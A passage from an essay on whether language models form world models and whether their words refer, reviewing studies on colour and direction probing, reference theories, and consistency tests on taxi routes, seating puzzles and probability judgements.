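This seems right for many of the options. A theory on which "harbour" means windmill on Mondays and harbour otherwise is needlessly complicated. But before the harbour is introduced, simplicity gives no reason to prefer either matching of the towns, because the two are equally simple. Guerzhoy also asks his students how the octopus might use tides, which it can feel, to work out which signals are about tides, and then build up from there to physics. That would work, but feeling the tide gives the octopus something besides text. He calls it "cheating" and asks whether constants such as $\pi$ could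 play the same role for a learner that has only the messages. They might help with mathematical words, but it is harder to see how they would help with words for ordinary objects such as coconuts.

### Colours and compass points

Colour is a good test of how much structure text carries, because researchers have measured how much colours appear to differ from one another. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) started from 330 colour chips, each named by 51 people. They kept the 18 most common colour words and gave each one a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space where the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They also put the words into sentences such as "the skirt is red" and recorded the internal activity of three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. These models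 date from 2018 to 2020 and learned by filling in missing words or spotting replaced ones, rather than by predicting the next token.

Abdou and colleagues then checked whether colours that look alike also produce similar activity. For example, violet looks more like purple than like olive, and the activity for "violet" may or may not show the same order. Kendall's $\tau$ summarises many such comparisons:

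$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreements} - \text{disagreements}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

The correlation is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 if the two orderings are unrelated. BERT scored 0.24 at its best layer (one stage of the network's processing). If we ignore ties, the orderings agreed about 62% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the correlations were no longer significant. Smaller versions of BERT mostly did worse, down to 0.08 for the smallest.

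So text carries information about how colours look, but 62% is a rough fit. An older method called fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers, did almost as well at 0.23. The models also matched warm colours (such as red and yellow) better than cool ones (such as blue and green), possibly because people use warm colour words more for objects they care about and cool ones more for backgrounds. Colour words that often appear in fixed phrases, like "Red Army" or "Black Death", fitted less well.

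The paper's second test is easier to do well on than its more impressive score suggests. Abdou and colleagues trained a linear map, a simple kind of probe, to predict each chip's colour from BERT's activity for the words people had used for it. The map explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation than it did when they shuffled the chips' colours. But BERT's activity has about a thousand dimensions and there are only 18 words, so a linear map can send each word to almost any colour. It would probably do well even if the activity for each word were arbitrary, because the names people give a chip already reveal a lot about its colour. That may be why simple counts of which words occur together scored 70 to 72 points.

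Neither test shows that text fixes what "red" refers to. Abdou and colleagues supplied the right pairing of words and colours and measured how well it fitted. There are $18! \approx 6.4 \times 10^{15}$ possible pairings, and the shuffling shows only that the right one fits better than typical wrong ones. A pairing that swapped "violet" and "purple" might fit about as well, since the match came mainly from broad groups of similar colours rather than the order within each group.

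Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested a case closer to the three towns. They described small worlds in text as grids of 0s containing a single 1, with one to eight rows and columns. For example, a 1 at the right-hand end of a row went with the word "right". Without changing the model's weights, they gave it a few grids with their answers and then asked it to name the position of the 1 in a new grid. They tested words like "left" and "up" as well as the eight compass directions.

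A model might do well at this because its training text contained similar grids. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the worlds, so that a 1 at the top might now be labelled "east". Rotation preserves the relations between the words: north is still opposite south, and northeast is still between north and east. They also made scrambled worlds, in which they assigned the words to places at random, destroying those relations. A model that had learned how the directions relate should do well in rotated worlds and badly in scrambled ones.

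GPT-3, the largest model tested, showed this pattern, doing much better in rotated worlds than in scrambled ones. It could also name some directions that hadn't appeared in its examples, such as "right" after examples of "left". The smaller models struggled.

Knowing how direction words relate can reduce the number of examples a learner needs from seven to as few as two. There are $8! = 40{,}320$ ways to assign eight direction words to eight directions, and a learner that doesn't know how the words relate would need seven examples to settle them all. If it knows which words name neighbouring directions, only 16 assignments remain, the eight rotations and their mirror images. An example of north leaves two, since east could still be on either side, and an example of east settles it. The relations alone can't reduce the 16 to one. In this experiment, the learner got the relations from text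 and used the examples to match the words to particular directions.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) later described a similar arrangement in a model's internal activity, where "left", "above" and "in front" are three perpendicular directions and "right" is the exact opposite of "left". This arrangement has the same problem as the letters about Ashby, because swapping left and right leaves all these relations unchanged.

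Results on how well models use direction words are mixed. *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a test in which GPT-4 explored a simple map through text and tracked every location correctly, but the test used only one map. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), GPT-4o passed 1.9% of a set of rotation tasks in English and 26.9% in Korean, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 8.3% in English and none in Korean. These weren't the strongest models of 2026. The gaps between languages suggest that a task's wording greatly affects the results. Failing at rotation doesn't show that "left" fails to refer to left, since many people are also bad at rotating things in their heads.

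### What a perfect learner could get from text

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) ask what an ideal learner could work out from unlimited text. They use programming languages, where meanings are exact. Programmers often write checks such as "assert x == 3", which show a reader that two expressions have the same value. Merrill and colleagues give the learner more information than any real text would, by letting it check whether any two expressions have the same value in any context.

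The learner's task is to *emulate* the language. It has to turn each expression $e$ into an internal representation $\mu(e)$, so that a second procedure $\delta$ can tell from the representations alone when two expressions are equal. If $v(e, \kappa)$ is the value of $e$ in context $\kappa$, the requirement is that

$$v(e,\kappa) = v(e',\kappa) \iff \delta(\mu(e), \mu(e'), \kappa) = 1$$

for all $e$ and $e'$ that are valid in $\kappa$.

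Merrill and colleagues prove that this is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as in plain arithmetic. The learner tries all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to $e$, and uses that string's position in the order as $\mu(e)$. "4" and "2+2" get the same position, which shows that they are equal.

Learning meaning from text can become impossible when the values of expressions depend on context. One example is a family of languages that differ only in a secret number $M$, which may be infinite. In each language, a program can check whether some number $n$ is less than $M$. Suppose the learner has tried every $n$ up to 1,000 and the answer was always "true". Then $M$ might be infinite, so that the answer is always "true", or 1,001, so that the answer changes at the next number. However many questions the learner asks, another language in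 the family gives the same answers so far and differs later.

This limit is real, but it depends on requiring the learner to be right in every one of infinitely many cases. If $n$ never exceeds a million, the learner can find what it needs to know about $M$ in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder. The problem also may not have much to do with text, since a person who could only test numbers one at a time would be stuck in the same way.

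The positive result is at least as interesting for the question of reference. The successful learner can determine that "4" equals "2+2", but nothing it has learned establishes that either stands for four. If we replaced every value in the language with a different one, keeping distinct values distinct, every equality check would come out the same. So even when text is enough to recover all the equalities, it may not be enough to determine what the expressions refer to.

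### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill think Bender and Koller overstate how much meaning depends on reference. Words like "justice" don't refer to any obvious object, and "perpetual motion machine" can't refer to a real one, but both are meaningful. We can even reason about the king of San Francisco, who doesn't exist, and conclude that he would live somewhere nice.

Most people picture a postage stamp as a small piece of sticky paper, but a stamp could be made of glass or be bigger than a house, and intelligent ants might use stamps made of scent. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, so "postage stamp" can't get its meaning from a list of objects. These stamps share a role. Roughly, you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver it. According to conceptual role theory, a word's meaning comes largely from how its concept relates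 to other concepts. Similarly, most people who use $f = ma$ can't say what force or mass ultimately is, but they know how the two are related.

A language model could learn many such roles from text, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we can't tell from a model's training data alone what meanings it has, and should look at how its internal states relate to each other. They grant that Bender and Koller's octopus lacks something, such as knowledge of what coconuts look like, but regard this as one missing part of a concept it otherwise has.

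This is a good reply to anyone who says that a model's words mean nothing. It is less helpful with the reference claim, because Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of meaning, and for words like "water" and "Ashby" it isn't optional. They do suggest that you can determine a word's reference from the right relations between concepts, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example challenges this. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, called XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both would have said the same things about "water" and drawn the same inferences. But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Since its conceptual role was the same on both planets, something besides that role must fix its reference.

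### Borrowing reference from other people

Putnam and Saul Kripke thought that what a word refers to depends largely on its history. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this view, called externalism, to language models. They start with ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail isn't about anyone. But if a student called Luke reads this sentence in a short article and texts it to a friend, he has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved incompleteness.

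Luke needs surprisingly little to refer to Peano. He has never met Peano, and the only substantial thing he believes about him is true of Gödel instead. Luke's word "Peano" still refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of it traces back to Peano. If it referred to whoever fits Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and Luke's text would be true rather than false. Experts can also help determine what a word refers to. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but when they say "beech" they mean whatever tree the experts call a beech.

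The same may be true of a language model. Each "Peano" in its training text has a history that leads back to Peano, so the text isn't only form. The letters about the three towns also have a history. If their writers called the eastern town Ashby, a model trained on the letters may refer to that town when it uses "Ashby", even though it can't work out which town that is. Bender and Koller mainly ask whether a model can learn what words refer to, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether its words refer. Luke's case shows that the two questions can have different answers.

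If this is right, a model's "water" could refer to water even if everything the model outputs about boiling is wrong, so showing that its words refer to things would not support the claim that it has a world model.

Whether a model's words refer to things then depends on whether the model belongs to the community, as Luke does and the ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open but argue against some reasons for saying no. One is that a speaker has to draw roughly the same inferences as other people, such as that an elm is a tree. Models should be good at this, since it concerns relations between words.

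A more serious difficulty is that reference may require certain intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that Kripke himself said that speakers who borrow a word must intend to use it as their community does. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes a similar point about Putnam, and calls it controversial whether a model could have such an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some intention may be necessary, but think it would have to be very undemanding, because a small child can refer to things without ever having thought about reference or linguistic communities.

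They end with the imagined case of Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends messages from his brain. If he learned to use it well and wrote "Get me out of here!" or something about Peano, most of us would accept that he was referring to things. This shows that isolation from the world doesn't by itself prevent someone from referring to it. But we readily assume that Izzy means something by his messages because he is a person, and whether a model means anything is the point in dispute. In a less fanciful case, Abdou and colleagues cite research showing that people blind from birth understand a good deal about which colours are similar. Hardly anyone would say that a blind person's word "red" isn't about red, but blind people, like Izzy, have intentions.

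Reference may be possible without intentions. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding", and argue that only a connection between representations and the world matters for reference. Linking the word "dog" to a picture of a dog isn't enough, because the picture is another representation and needs its own connection to the world. So training on images, which many current models have had, doesn't settle whether their words refer to things. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, is more cautious, allowing models only a derivative kind of reference that depends on human language.

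Coelho Mollo and Millière's own suggestion relies on a model's training history. In one family of theories, an internal state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and it gets that function from learning or selection. A frog's visual signal may represent flies because the signal persisted in the species by helping frogs catch them. Training on text rewards a model for matching text, so it is doubtful that its states get the function of tracking things such as water. Further training on human ratings can reward answers for being true, which may give some states a function that involves the world.

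This works only if the raters reward true answers, not just answers that look right to them. If they approve 120 °C as the answer for the cooker on the mountain, training favours states that track what the raters believe about water.

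## Testing whether answers describe one consistent world

Suppose a model gives the air pressure at 3,000 metres as 70 kPa, the boiling point of water at 70 kPa as 90 °C, and the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres as 95 °C. At least one of these answers is wrong, because the first two imply that water boils at 90 °C at 3,000 metres. You could work this out without measuring anything, though you might not know which answer is wrong.

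This suggests a way to test the world-model claim from text alone. A tester can ask many related questions and check whether all the answers could be true at once. Answers that a model works out from one world model should be consistent with each other. If they come from separate stored sentences and rules of thumb instead, nothing makes them consistent, and enough questions should turn up a contradiction.

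### Histories that lead to the same state

Vafa and colleagues proved that perfect next-token prediction recovers a simple world. They also developed two tests for models that predict imperfectly. The tests rely on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules.

The theorem lets you identify the states of such a world from what can happen in it. Two histories, meaning sequences of moves so far, belong to the same group if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. By the theorem, the simplest machine that follows the rules has one state for each group. Histories that lead to the same state therefore have the same possible futures, and if two histories lead to different states, some continuation, perhaps a long one, is legal after only one of them.

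Suppose the door from earlier starts shut. The histories "open" and "open, close, open" both leave it open, so the same moves are legal from then on. The history "open, close" leaves it shut. The continuation "close" separates this history from the other two, since nobody can close a door that is already shut.

A model that has recovered a world should treat histories in the same way, which gives two things to measure:

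- Compression: after two histories that lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations.
- Distinction: after two histories that lead to different states, the model should allow different continuations, and they should differ where the world's rules say they do.

To score distinction, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be histories that lead to different states. Let $B$ be the set of continuations that are legal after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$, each cut off at the move where the difference first shows. For the histories "open" and "open, close", $B$ contains only "close". If $L^m(s)$ is again the set of sequences that the model could produce after $s$, then

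$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B|}.$$

The numerator counts the sequences in $B$ that the model allows after $s_1$ and rejects after $s_2$, so recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real. Two histories that lead to the same state have no real differences, so any distinction the model makes between them is an error.

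A model has to do well on both tests. The uniform guesser from cumulative Connect-4 treats all histories alike, so it compresses perfectly, but its recall is zero. A model that responded differently to every history would have the opposite problem.

Real networks give every token at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a move as allowed only if its probability is above 1%. They also can't check every continuation, so for the compression test they sample 30 that the model produces after one history in a pair and check whether it also allows them after the other. A single disagreement gives the pair a score of zero, which is a strict standard. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of causing a disagreement, about half of all pairs would fail.

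### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each connecting two intersections. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote each ride as a line of text containing the start, the destination, and a list of directions such as north or southwest. They then trained networks from scratch to predict the next direction, without giving them a map.

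One network was trained on the shortest route for each ride. Its preferred next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. For pairs of places that hadn't appeared together in its training data, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. A reader could easily conclude from this that the network had learned the map.

Its compression score was 0.10. When two routes led to the same corner with the same destination ahead, the network usually allowed some continuation after one route that it rejected after the other. Another network, trained on rides that wandered at random, did much better:

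| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% detours | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% detours | 0% | 97% |
| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0% | 74% |

The detours show the practical effect of the result. At each step, with the probability shown, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. A driver with a map would find a new route. The network trained on shortest routes had no wrong turns in its training data, and replacing one turn in ten made nearly all its routes fail.

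The difference could come from the variety of the random walks, the size of the network or the amount of training data. The random-walk network had about 17 times as many weights and trained on 91 million rides rather than 2.9 million. A third network helps separate these explanations. It was as large as the random-walk network and trained on 31 million rides that followed the shortest routes, with some variation for traffic. Its compression score was only 0.05, so size and a tenfold increase in data weren't enough to produce a high score. Networks trained on the board game Othello followed a similar pattern. One trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and one trained on artificially generated games scored 0.98.

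Even the random-walk network produced routes that did not fit any sensible map. Vafa and colleagues collected its routes between 6,400 pairs of places and used an algorithm to draw a map from them. The algorithm used real streets whenever it could and invented one only when a route required it. The map still included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers to cross others.

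To test whether the network had learned the correct map and only made occasional errors, the researchers took correct routes, added random errors at the network's own error rate, and drew the map again. The new map looked much more like Manhattan than the one drawn from the network's routes. This rules out errors scattered evenly at random as the explanation, but not errors that cluster in particular situations.

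Part of the shortfall came from stopping the training early. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random walks for six passes instead of one. Their standard network scored 0.65 on compression and produced valid routes 85% of the time with 75% detours. When they also trained a network to make its next internal state predictable from the current one and the next token, the compression score rose to 0.71 and the share of valid routes to 95%. Ordinary training does not directly encourage a network to summarise a history as a single state, because the network can look back at every earlier token.

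### Knowing the map but losing the place

The researchers who drew the strange map took it as evidence that the network was very far from recovering the real map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion.

They inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, each pair leading to the same corner. In every case, including the 94 pairs that failed the test, they could read the correct corner off the network's activity after both routes. The network had represented the two routes as leading to the same place, and the disagreement in the failed pairs arose later in the ride.

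The problem arose mainly when the taxi had already made many turns and was still far from its destination, which was rare in training. The network's signal for its current position then weakened, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. To confirm that distance mattered, Beckmann and colleagues kept the opening routes fixed and moved the destination farther away. Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although they could still read the correct intersection from the network after both opening routes in 99.8% of conditions. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout the ride, compression on the standard test rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

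A low compression score shows that a model's answers don't describe one consistent world. The model may still have a world model but make mistakes when using it, just as a person who knows a city well can get lost on a long walk in the dark.

The test did rank the networks correctly. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the network trained on shortest routes, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk network. So the shortest-route network does seem to have failed because its map was poor, and it would have been a mistake to infer a good map from its excellent routes.

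### Three people in three seats

The taxi networks were trained only on directions, so Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general language models on a seating puzzle. In the puzzle, three people sit in three seats, and the model is given a series of statements about who sits where. In results that are now dated, GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements determined the whole arrangement.

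In the compression test, the statements could leave more than one seating possible. For example, "B is in seat 2" and "A is two seats away from C" lead to the same state, because both put B in the middle and leave open which end A and C each take. A model should therefore make the same judgement after either statement about whether "A is in seat 1" could come next. GPT-4 passed for only 21% of the states tested, and its distinction recall was 0.56. The best compression score among the eight models was 0.53, for a version of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5.

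The 21% score makes GPT-4 look less consistent than it was, because the researchers tried up to five further statements for each state and counted a single disagreement as failure. If disagreements were independent, a disagreement rate of about 27% per statement would produce this score, and random mistakes on about 16% of individual judgements would produce that rate. GPT-4 could have had a reasonable method and applied it unreliably. Still, anyone who relied on its perfect score for complete puzzles would have expected far fewer mistakes on this test.

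Another way to test consistency is to translate a description and ask about the same scene in each language. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 90% on yes-or-no rotation questions in English, but no more than 3% in most other languages on questions about the same scenes.

### Probabilities that have to add up

Street maps and seating plans have exact rules, but many questions people ask a model have no certain answer, and a sensible reply is a probability. Probabilities also have to be consistent with one another, and *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether those of seven current models are.

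The rule in question is the law of total probability. Let $X$ be an event and $Z$ something that bears on it. Either $Z$ is true or it isn't, so

$$P(X) = P(Z)\,P(X \mid Z) + P(\text{not } Z)\,P(X \mid \text{not } Z),$$

where $P(X \mid Z)$ is the probability of $X$ if $Z$ is true. Potash asked for each of these quantities in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't see its other answers and adjust them to match.

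One item concerns whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Three news sources have reported on it, and they disagree. Some sources are careful and usually right, while careless ones are right only slightly more than half the time. The model sees the sources' track records and has to judge how far to trust them. The Vigoum Gazette reports that the plant will stay open, but its record suggests that it is probably careless. The correct figures are:

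- a 25.8% chance that the Gazette is careful, and 74.2% that it is careless
- an 11.4% chance that the plant closes if the Gazette is careful
- a 37.4% chance that the plant closes if the Gazette is careless.

Together they give

$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 \approx 0.307.$$

A model that gives these figures should also give a probability of about 31% when asked directly whether the plant will close. If it gives 40%, its direct answer is nine percentage points higher than its figures imply.

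Potash measures the gap in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so that a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The most consistent models were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, with an average gap of 0.08, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with 0.12. Their average gaps in percentage points were 1.5 and 1.9. The average log-odds gap was 0.15 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, 0.21 for Grok 4.7, 0.26 for both Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and faster model.

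A gap can arise because a model's answers are unstable or because they really conflict. To tell these apart, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while many of Gemini's stayed. Averaging several answers would therefore reduce GLM's gaps more than Gemini's. Persistent gaps are more worrying for the world-model claim, because unstable answers may be noisy reports of one underlying judgement, while a lasting conflict suggests that the model reaches the direct answer and its components in different ways.

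A question about batteries produced such a conflict. A factory had 300 batteries from two production lines, and technicians had used slow charging mostly on the older line, whose slow-charged batteries lasted better. The task was to find the chance that a battery would last if technicians charged it slowly regardless of its line. The correct answer is 60.5%. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67.35%, which is the share that lasted among the batteries technicians had chosen to charge slowly. That figure doesn't account for their having chosen mostly batteries from the older line. Yet the model answered every component question correctly, and those answers combine to give 60.5%.

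Within every model, larger gaps between the direct answer and the figure implied by the components went with larger errors. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when the gap was at most 0.1. This makes the check useful where nobody knows the right answer, though part of the relationship is arithmetic, because two figures that disagree can't both be right.

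But a model's direct answer can match the one implied by its other answers, and both can be wrong. Suppose a model gives the Gazette a 50% chance of being careful, and puts the chance of closure at 20% if it is careful and 60% if it isn't. These answers imply a 40% chance of closure. If the model also says 40% when asked directly, its gap is zero, although the correct figure is 31%. A model that answered "50%" to every question would pass too, for the same reason that the uniform guesser passes the compression test. In Potash's results, even when GPT-6.1 Sol's gap was at most 0.1, its direct answers were on average 0.25 from the truth. Some of that error comes from how the model turns words such as "usually" into numbers, because the study's answer key gives each of those words an exact value.

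### Sixteen questions and one degree of belief

Potash's check compares a few answers at a time. Smolin and Wilder (2026) used a broader one in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. If a model has a settled estimate of how likely something is, that estimate should show in all its related answers and recommendations. Researchers should therefore be able to infer the estimate from some answers and use it to predict the others.

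They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They gave the models sixteen prompts for each case. Three were questions about probability, such as how likely the patient was to have the disease, and thirteen were requests for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

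Many of the decision prompts were the same problem worded differently. In one version, the rule was to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, a bet won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. In a third, missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. Someone who maximises the expected score should say yes in all three versions when the probability is above 20%, and no when it is below.

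Smolin and Wilder assume that one number, $z$, lies behind all sixteen answers to a case. It is the model's degree of belief that the event is true. Their formula for a yes-or-no decision can be written as

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}) = b\,[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(t)],$$

where $\text{logit}(p)$ is the log-odds of $p$, $t$ is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and $b$ sets how sharply it switches. With $t = 0.2$ and $b = 4$, a model with a 30% degree of belief would recommend screening about 90% of the time, and one with 10% would do so about 4% of the time. The researchers estimated $t$ and $b$ for each prompt from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred $z$ from the probability answers alone and predicted the decisions, then did the reverse.

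This worked well for the most capable models. Given two cases where the model responded differently, the prediction put them in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number made hardly any difference. The predictions for these models also stayed accurate when the researchers estimated the formula in two domains and applied it to the third. In the best models, the answer to a plain request for a probability had more than 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers combined.

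Weaker models were less predictable, and their answers depended more on how a problem was presented. These models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. Smolin and Wilder don't treat this as proof that such models have no beliefs, since people also respond differently to bets.

One number can predict sixteen answers even if it is a poor estimate. A model that estimated the risk of kidney disease entirely from the patient's age would give older patients higher probabilities, recommend screening them more often and accept more bets that they were ill. Its answers would fit the formula closely even if it had learned nothing about kidneys. The result shows that the answers to a case share a source, but that source could be a crude rule.

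The model's weights don't fix the source either. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write out their reasoning about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. The same model can therefore produce different degrees of belief from the same evidence in different conversations.

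### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

Whether $z$ should be called a "belief" is a philosophical question. In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett contrasts two views. Having a belief might be like having a virus, a fact about what is inside you that an outsider can only guess at. Or it might be more like having style, where there is no hidden fact beyond what a good observer can make of your conduct.

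The view that compares belief to style is called interpretationism. In the version Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system need not be conscious or intelligent, and very simple creatures may qualify. If interpretationism is right, Smolin and Wilder's results are close to direct evidence that capable models have beliefs, at least about patients and werewolves. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether it is right, but argue that, whatever beliefs really are, it is useful to know when we can predict what a model will do by attributing beliefs to it.

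*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a rival to interpretationism, representationalism, on which having a belief involves having a suitable internal representation. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. The world-model claim fits representationalism because it concerns an internal state that the model uses. Someone could accept that a model has beliefs in the interpretationist sense and still not know whether the world-model claim is true. On a strict interpretationist view, even Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a table, has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its replies well.

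It is also hard to infer particular beliefs from behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that some philosophers hold there can never be a single correct way to do this. Suppose a model declines a bet that wins two points if a patient is ill and loses one point otherwise. If it gives gains and losses equal weight, it must put the probability of illness below one third. But if it gives a lost point three times the weight of a gained one, it should decline whenever the probability is below 60%. An observer can therefore explain the refusal by a low degree of belief or by a strong aversion to losses.

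Asking more questions helps, so it makes sense to use sixteen prompts rather than one. Smolin and Wilder also fix the scale by assuming that the probabilities a model states match its degree of belief on average. This is a reasonable way to make the numbers comparable, but it assumes part of the report claim. If a model always stated the probability a typical doctor would give, and made decisions to match, the method would record the doctor's opinion as the model's own.

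Language models are harder to interpret than people in this respect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also treats beliefs as whatever helps to predict behaviour, but notes that a model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. A model's answers may therefore be consistent within one conversation but conflict with its answers in the next.

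### Consistent answers about a false world

A consistent set of answers can still be a lie or an honest mistake, so it would help if training favoured the truth over consistent errors. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether it does. Krestnikov trained small networks on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He compared the probability a network gave to the correct solution with the total probability it gave to all the wrong solutions his method could have generated. A network that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50%.

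When the errors were random, the largest of these networks, with 86 million weights, gave the correct solution 59.0%. When the errors all followed one false rule for each type of problem, it gave the correct solution 48.8%, which was below 50% mostly because the false solutions were shorter. Training did not tend to filter out a falsehood as regular as the truth. These networks are tiny by current standards, the smaller ones showed no preference for the truth even against random errors, and there was one false rule of a different kind over which the truth was favored. But there is no obvious reason to expect prediction alone to reject a consistent error that is as common in the training text as the truth.

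Errors are harder to keep consistent across a wider range of questions. Suppose a model adds 1 to every product, so it answers that 3 × 4 is 13. Its multiplication answers agree with one another, but they conflict with its addition if it also answers that 4 + 4 + 4 is 12. A mistake in mathematics has so many consequences that a broad set of questions will probably expose it.

Mistakes about particular things in the world may have fewer consequences. Suppose a model treats a pressure cooker as holding a total pressure of 200 kPa at every altitude, instead of about 100 kPa above the surrounding air. It will answer that the cooker has the same total pressure at sea level and at 3,000 metres, that water in it boils at about 120 °C at both altitudes, and that lentils take equally long to cook. These answers could all be true together, because an engineer could build such a cooker, but they aren't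 true of ordinary cookers. Further questions about the physics of boiling won't reveal the mistake.

A model that has correctly learned how the cooker works could give the same answers by imitating people who share this misconception. It could also fail a consistency test by imitating someone who is confused about pressure.

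## Testing whether knowledge carries over to new tasks

Storing answers or imitating people helps much less with a task that nobody has written about. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that this is largely why people care whether someone understands a subject. A student's mental model of how the subject fits together is a reason to trust them with new problems.

Another way to test the world-model claim is to teach a model something new that depends on facts it has supposedly learned, and see how much help it needs. Suppose a tester invents a label, "zib", decides which pots of water are zib based only on the pressure on the water, and shows a model a few dozen labelled pots. The water in an open pot at sea level is at a pressure of 101 kPa, as is the water in a pressure cooker at 3,000 metres that holds 31 kPa above the surrounding air. A model that sorts pots by pressure will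 give these two the same label, while one that sorts them by altitude may give them different labels.

### Made-up labels

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a measurement. Their simplest world is a line of five positions, along which a walker can step left, step right or stay put. The method goes like this:

1. Train a network to predict the next step in a large number of walks.
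2. Give each position a made-up label, 0 or 1, at random.
3. Fine-tune the network on 100 examples, each pairing a walk with the label of the position where it ends.
4. Have the network label other walks.
5. Go back to the original network and repeat with new labels, 100 times in all.

From the left-hand end of the line, the walks "right" and "right, right, left" finish in the same place. A network that goes by position should therefore give them the same label in every round. Two walks that finish in different places should get different labels in about half the rounds. If $\phi(x)$ is the state that a sequence $x$ leads to and $\hat m(x)$ is the label the network gives it, the two scores come from

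$$\Pr[\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')] \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\hat m(x) \neq \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')].$$

The researchers rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative network would get. They call the method an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some rules rather than others when many fit the examples. Unlike the probes described earlier, this one uses only the network's outputs.

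One of the networks was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. On the five-position line, the next step it rated most likely was always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for treating walks to the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An older design called an LSTM, which carries a running summary from one step to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures.

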